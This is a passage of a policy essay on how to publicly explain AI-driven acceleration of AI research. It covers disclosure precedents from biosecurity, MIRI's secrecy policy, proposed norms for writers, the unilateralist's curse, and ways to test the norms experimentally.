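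The biggest difference from AI is that a software maker can usually fix a security flaw, which ends the need for secrecy. No one can patch recursive self-improvement, so a 90-day delay in publishing would help only if someone had a plan for using the time.

### Biosecurity and its awkward cases

In biology there is often no quick fix either. Gregory Lewis and colleagues argued in a 2019 paper on information hazards in biotechnology that scientists should try to foresee hazards before starting the work, and weigh how much the results would help well-meaning and malicious people. They should then choose the form of disclosure that most disadvantages the malicious ones. This often means telling the few officials or scientists who can reduce a risk before telling everyone else.

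One of their cases shows how hard this is once the work exists. In 2011 two teams altered bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. An American advisory board asked the journals to print the conclusions without the methods, but reversed its advice within months, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. One difficulty was that nobody had a workable way to give the details only to the researchers who needed them. The controversy later helped bring restraint. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the American government paused funding for some experiments of this kind until December 2017. The public debate before the pause required an explanation of what the scientists were doing and why it might be dangerous, but not instructions for doing it.

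Withholding information can also cause problems. In 2013, scientists who reported a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. Other laboratories eventually tested the toxin and found that an existing antitoxin did work. Withholding the sequence had made it harder for other scientists to discover that the toxin was less dangerous than it seemed.

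Private warnings suit biology better than AI. A scientist who finds a dangerous mutation can tell a health agency, whose job is to prevent outbreaks. The officials who would first hear about a breakthrough in automated AI research may want their country to have it. Voters also can't push for restraint if they don't know about the subject.

### The institute that changed its mind

In November 2018 Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced that MIRI would keep most of its new research private by default. Staff would publish a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety. Soares worried that some results might help people build dangerous AI sooner, and he thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to consider publication at every step.

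By the end of 2020, MIRI had concluded that its main new line of research had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research, and it has since campaigned for a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI.

MIRI's stated reason for this change was that its leaders had lost hope that technical research would succeed in time, not that secrecy had failed. Outsiders can't tell whether its secrecy delayed anything dangerous, because they can't see what it withheld. MIRI could also keep its research notes private while telling everyone that superintelligence might kill them, as Soares's preference for blunt warnings would allow.

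### Four classes of content

These precedents suggest sorting an explanation by what each part gives to different readers.

| Class | Example | What the public gets | What a developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| General mechanism | Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI | A reason to care, and to prepare before the process is obvious | Almost nothing for the leaders, and perhaps a new interest for a company that had ignored the idea |
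| Aggregate evidence of progress | AI completes 26% of a company's research with only high-level supervision | A way to judge whether the process has begun and whether a rule is working | Confirmation that the approach works, and a target to measure itself against |
| Rivals' standing and dates | One company is four months ahead and expects to automate its research by spring | Some idea of how long governments have | A reason to hurry, especially if the gap is small |
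| Usable research methods | How to divide a project among agents, or which training technique failed | Very little, though outside safety researchers may need it | Months of saved work |

Explaining the general mechanism easily offers the public the best balance of benefit and risk, since it has been in print since 1965, and explaining usable methods offers the worst. The middle two classes are harder to judge, because people can use the same figure to justify a new law or to reassure an investor.

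The boundaries also move as an explanation becomes more detailed. A figure for a whole company is aggregate evidence, but a competitor can start to learn what to copy from a breakdown by task that shows where agents succeed and where they waste computing power. Goldschmidt's comment on the Smyth Report suggests that "which approaches worked" belongs among the methods, even if the text doesn't explain how to carry them out. Two aggregate figures published side by side can also reveal who is ahead.

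For the middle classes of information, companies could give different readers different amounts of detail. They could promptly report exact figures to governments and independent evaluators, then publish ranges or industry totals some months later. In Ding's model of safety warnings, confidential reports gave defenders most of what they needed while provoking competitors much less. But the public would have to trust the people who saw the exact figures, and the published ranges would have to be narrow enough for voters to notice a sudden change.

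### Candidate norms

Nobody has tested a set of norms for explaining AI, so the support for each candidate norm comes mostly from other fields or from reasoning.

| Norm | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out usable research methods | Analogy | Full disclosure of software flaws brings attacks forward, and suicides by a reported method rise |
| Describe the danger wherever you describe the prize | Evidence for half of it, argument for the rest | Warnings raise public concern in experiments, but only game theory suggests that the pairing would restrain a government |
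| Don't call the outcome inevitable | Argument | Several builders have said they build AI because nobody can stop it, though no one has shown that they got this belief from explanations |
| Don't present AI as a race one side must win | Analogy | Sears's case studies of earlier threats, and the response to Khrushchev's boasts about missiles |
| State how uncertain the forecast is | Argument | In race models, exaggerated confidence can make a small lead look decisive |
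| Name something that readers can do | Analogy | Stories of coping slightly reduce suicidal thoughts in randomised trials |

**Leaving out methods** is the easiest of these norms to recommend, because a general reader loses almost nothing. It is also the norm that a company could most easily abuse, by calling an embarrassing fact a dangerous method. Governments have long had this problem. Aftergood (2011) reviewed official secrecy under President Obama and found that the principles for classifying information were too broad to guide the officials who applied them, so their decisions tended to reflect other things, including "bureaucratic self-interest".

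A narrow rule for withholding information would help. It could cover only information that would save a competent developer a given amount of work, such as three months, much as the Smyth Report's rules referred to 15 scientists and a year. It could also exclude evidence of accidents, misconduct or failed safeguards, however embarrassing. An outside reviewer who had seen the full text could state publicly whether the cuts changed its conclusions. Anything withheld could become public after a fixed period unless the reviewer renewed the restriction. Kokotajlo's disclosure proposals would go much further, but they deal with the same conflict of interest.

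**Describing the danger alongside the prize** makes more sense for AI than for biosecurity, where the danger itself can tempt a terrorist. In the earlier two-government game, news of a larger prize could cancel out a warning, so a writer who mentions the prize also has to make the danger credible, which a token sentence about risk at the end probably won't do.

One objection to the norms against inevitability and race framing is that following them would require some forecasters to lie. Some people sincerely believe that an intelligence explosion is nearly certain, or that two companies are nearly tied. A writer who thinks the chance is 90% should say 90%. If a norm led writers to report a lower number, they would mislead the public and soon lose its trust.

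A forecaster can meet most of the objection by giving the conditions along with the number. "There is a 90% chance if no government intervenes" can be as honest as "there is a 90% chance", and it tells readers what the forecast depends on. It also avoids part of the problem with self-defeating forecasts, since a successful intervention would not make the conditional statement false. When describing a race, a writer can report evidence that two companies are close without adding that the loser will be ruined. If the writer thinks the loser would be ruined, the same text should explain what would happen to the winner if it lost control of its AI.

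**Stating uncertainty** can mislead when done selectively. A company that wants to avoid regulation can stress every doubt about the danger while sounding confident about its revenue. Writers should therefore be as open about uncertainty in the benefits as in the risks, and say exactly what is uncertain. Readers learn more from "nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs" than from "experts disagree".

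**Naming an action** would address Saffron Huang's complaint that *AI 2027* left readers with little to do. News organisations may reasonably refuse to tell readers which law to support, but they can report that a committee is taking evidence and give the deadline for submitting it. WHO's advice to list only a few support services may apply here too, because few readers are likely to act on any of 15 proposals for global governance.

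All of these norms are hard to enforce, some more than others. A single leak can undo months of withholding a method. Framing norms can help even when some people ignore them, since a careful newspaper article can help its own readers even if a careless one appears the same day. Companies preparing to sell shares also have to tell American investors about important risks and developments, so no voluntary norm could keep all news of progress out of a prospectus.

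The law is a poor substitute for such norms. In the United States, information about nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment someone writes it down, even if that person used only public sources. In 1979 the government used this principle to try to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Its author, the activist Howard Morland, wanted to show that secrecy was preventing public debate. A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar material. Norms for explaining AI would do less harm to critics like Morland if they were voluntary and clearly allowed people to expose what a company was doing wrong.

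### The norms at work

This invented passage breaks every one of them:

> Within 18 months, AI will be building its own successors, and nothing can stop it. Northgate Labs is just four months ahead of its closest foreign rival, and whoever gets there first will dominate the world economy for good. Northgate's secret is to give each problem to 40 competing agents, let a second team of agents grade the results, and train the next model on the winners. Countries that hesitate will be left behind.

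A version that follows the norms might read:

> AI systems at Northgate Labs now complete about a fifth of the company's research with little supervision, according to an outside evaluator. If that share keeps rising, AI could eventually design its own successors, and progress might become too fast for regulators to follow. The evaluator puts the chance of this at about one in four over the next three years if governments do nothing new, but says nobody knows how much a shortage of computing power would slow progress. Faster research could bring new medicines sooner, but it could also produce systems that their makers can't control, which would endanger people in every country, including the one where they were built. The evaluator withheld some details of how Northgate runs its agents, and an independent reviewer agreed that they don't affect these findings. Parliament is taking evidence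 until 30 March on a bill that would require companies to publish such figures every quarter.

The second version is more than twice as long and much duller, so fewer people would read it or pass it on. If the first version reached ten times as many voters, a campaigner might reasonably accept some of its faults. The second version also lowers the forecast from a certainty to one in four, which is legitimate only because the invented evaluator believes that figure. A writer with good evidence for a higher figure should print it.

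Some useful information has disappeared as well. Diplomats trying to arrange a halt would want to know about the four-month lead, which is a reason to report it to governments privately. The figure of a fifth is still there, and a competitor could learn something from it, but removing it would leave the public with a claim they couldn't check.

### Who should decide

The person who wrote an explanation is often the worst judge of whether to publish it, even if that person means well. Suppose five organisations independently discover the same method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each organisation has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would help. The chance that at least one publishes is

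1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

When any member of a group can act alone, whoever is most optimistic about acting in effect makes the decision, and that person is more likely than the others to be mistaken. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. The problem gets worse as the group grows. If each of 20 organisations independently has a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 88%. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that before going ahead, people should ask why others with the same information have held back, and be readier to defer to the group.

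If the five organisations had agreed to publish only with a majority in favour, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall to just under 1%. Giving each of them a veto would reduce it further, but would make it more likely that they wrongly block publication. If publication would help, and each organisation has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 41% chance that at least one blocks it. The curse is therefore a reason to decide together whether to publish, rather than a reason to stay silent.

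These figures assume that the organisations make their mistakes independently. People who work on AI safety read the same essays and go to the same conferences, so they may all be wrong at once. A vote would then offer little protection. The calculation also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. An AI company deciding whether to publish a method may care mainly about its competitors, and being more modest about its own judgement would not correct for that.

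Who decides what to publish should depend on the type of content. Nobody should have to ask permission to explain the general mechanism, which anyone can find in a library. Companies could publish aggregate evidence by default, with an independent evaluator checking any decision to withhold it. Governments could receive details about rivals' standing and dates first, then publish a less precise version.

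Only usable methods seem to justify a committee. Gregory Breit's 1940 committee on fission papers is a promising model, since it worked without government involvement. A committee for AI would need members from outside the leading companies, and should publish how many papers it held back and for how long. Its job would be much harder than Breit's, because most frontier research never reaches a journal and AI companies are not under wartime pressure to cooperate.

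### Testing the norms

Researchers could test five framing norms in one experiment by writing 32 versions of the same explanation, one for each combination of norms followed and broken, and randomly assigning each participant one version. Every participant would then contribute to the estimate of every norm's effect. If 10% of readers normally do something that might speed up AI, such as asking for details of an investment in an AI startup, the researchers would need about 1,370 people in total to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 15%. Recruiting that many senior officials would be hard, but engineers and private investors are more numerous.

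The researchers should measure understanding as well as behaviour. After reading, participants could estimate how likely an intelligence explosion is and how many organisations could cause one, and name the main obstacles. Specialists who have seen the unredacted evidence could then check the answers. The norms would have the same flaw as the Smyth Report if readers of the redacted version consistently overrated clever ideas and overlooked computing power.

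A company could test whether withholding a technique's details slows competitors by recruiting two groups of its own engineers who hadn't worked on it. Both would get the public explanation and the same computing budget, but only one would get the withheld details. If the group with the details took one month to reproduce a small version of the result and the other took four, withholding them would delay a similar competitor by roughly three months. If the difference were only a few days, the company would have little justification for keeping the details secret. An outside evaluator should choose the techniques and publish the times, since the company might otherwise test only the secrets it already knew were worth keeping.
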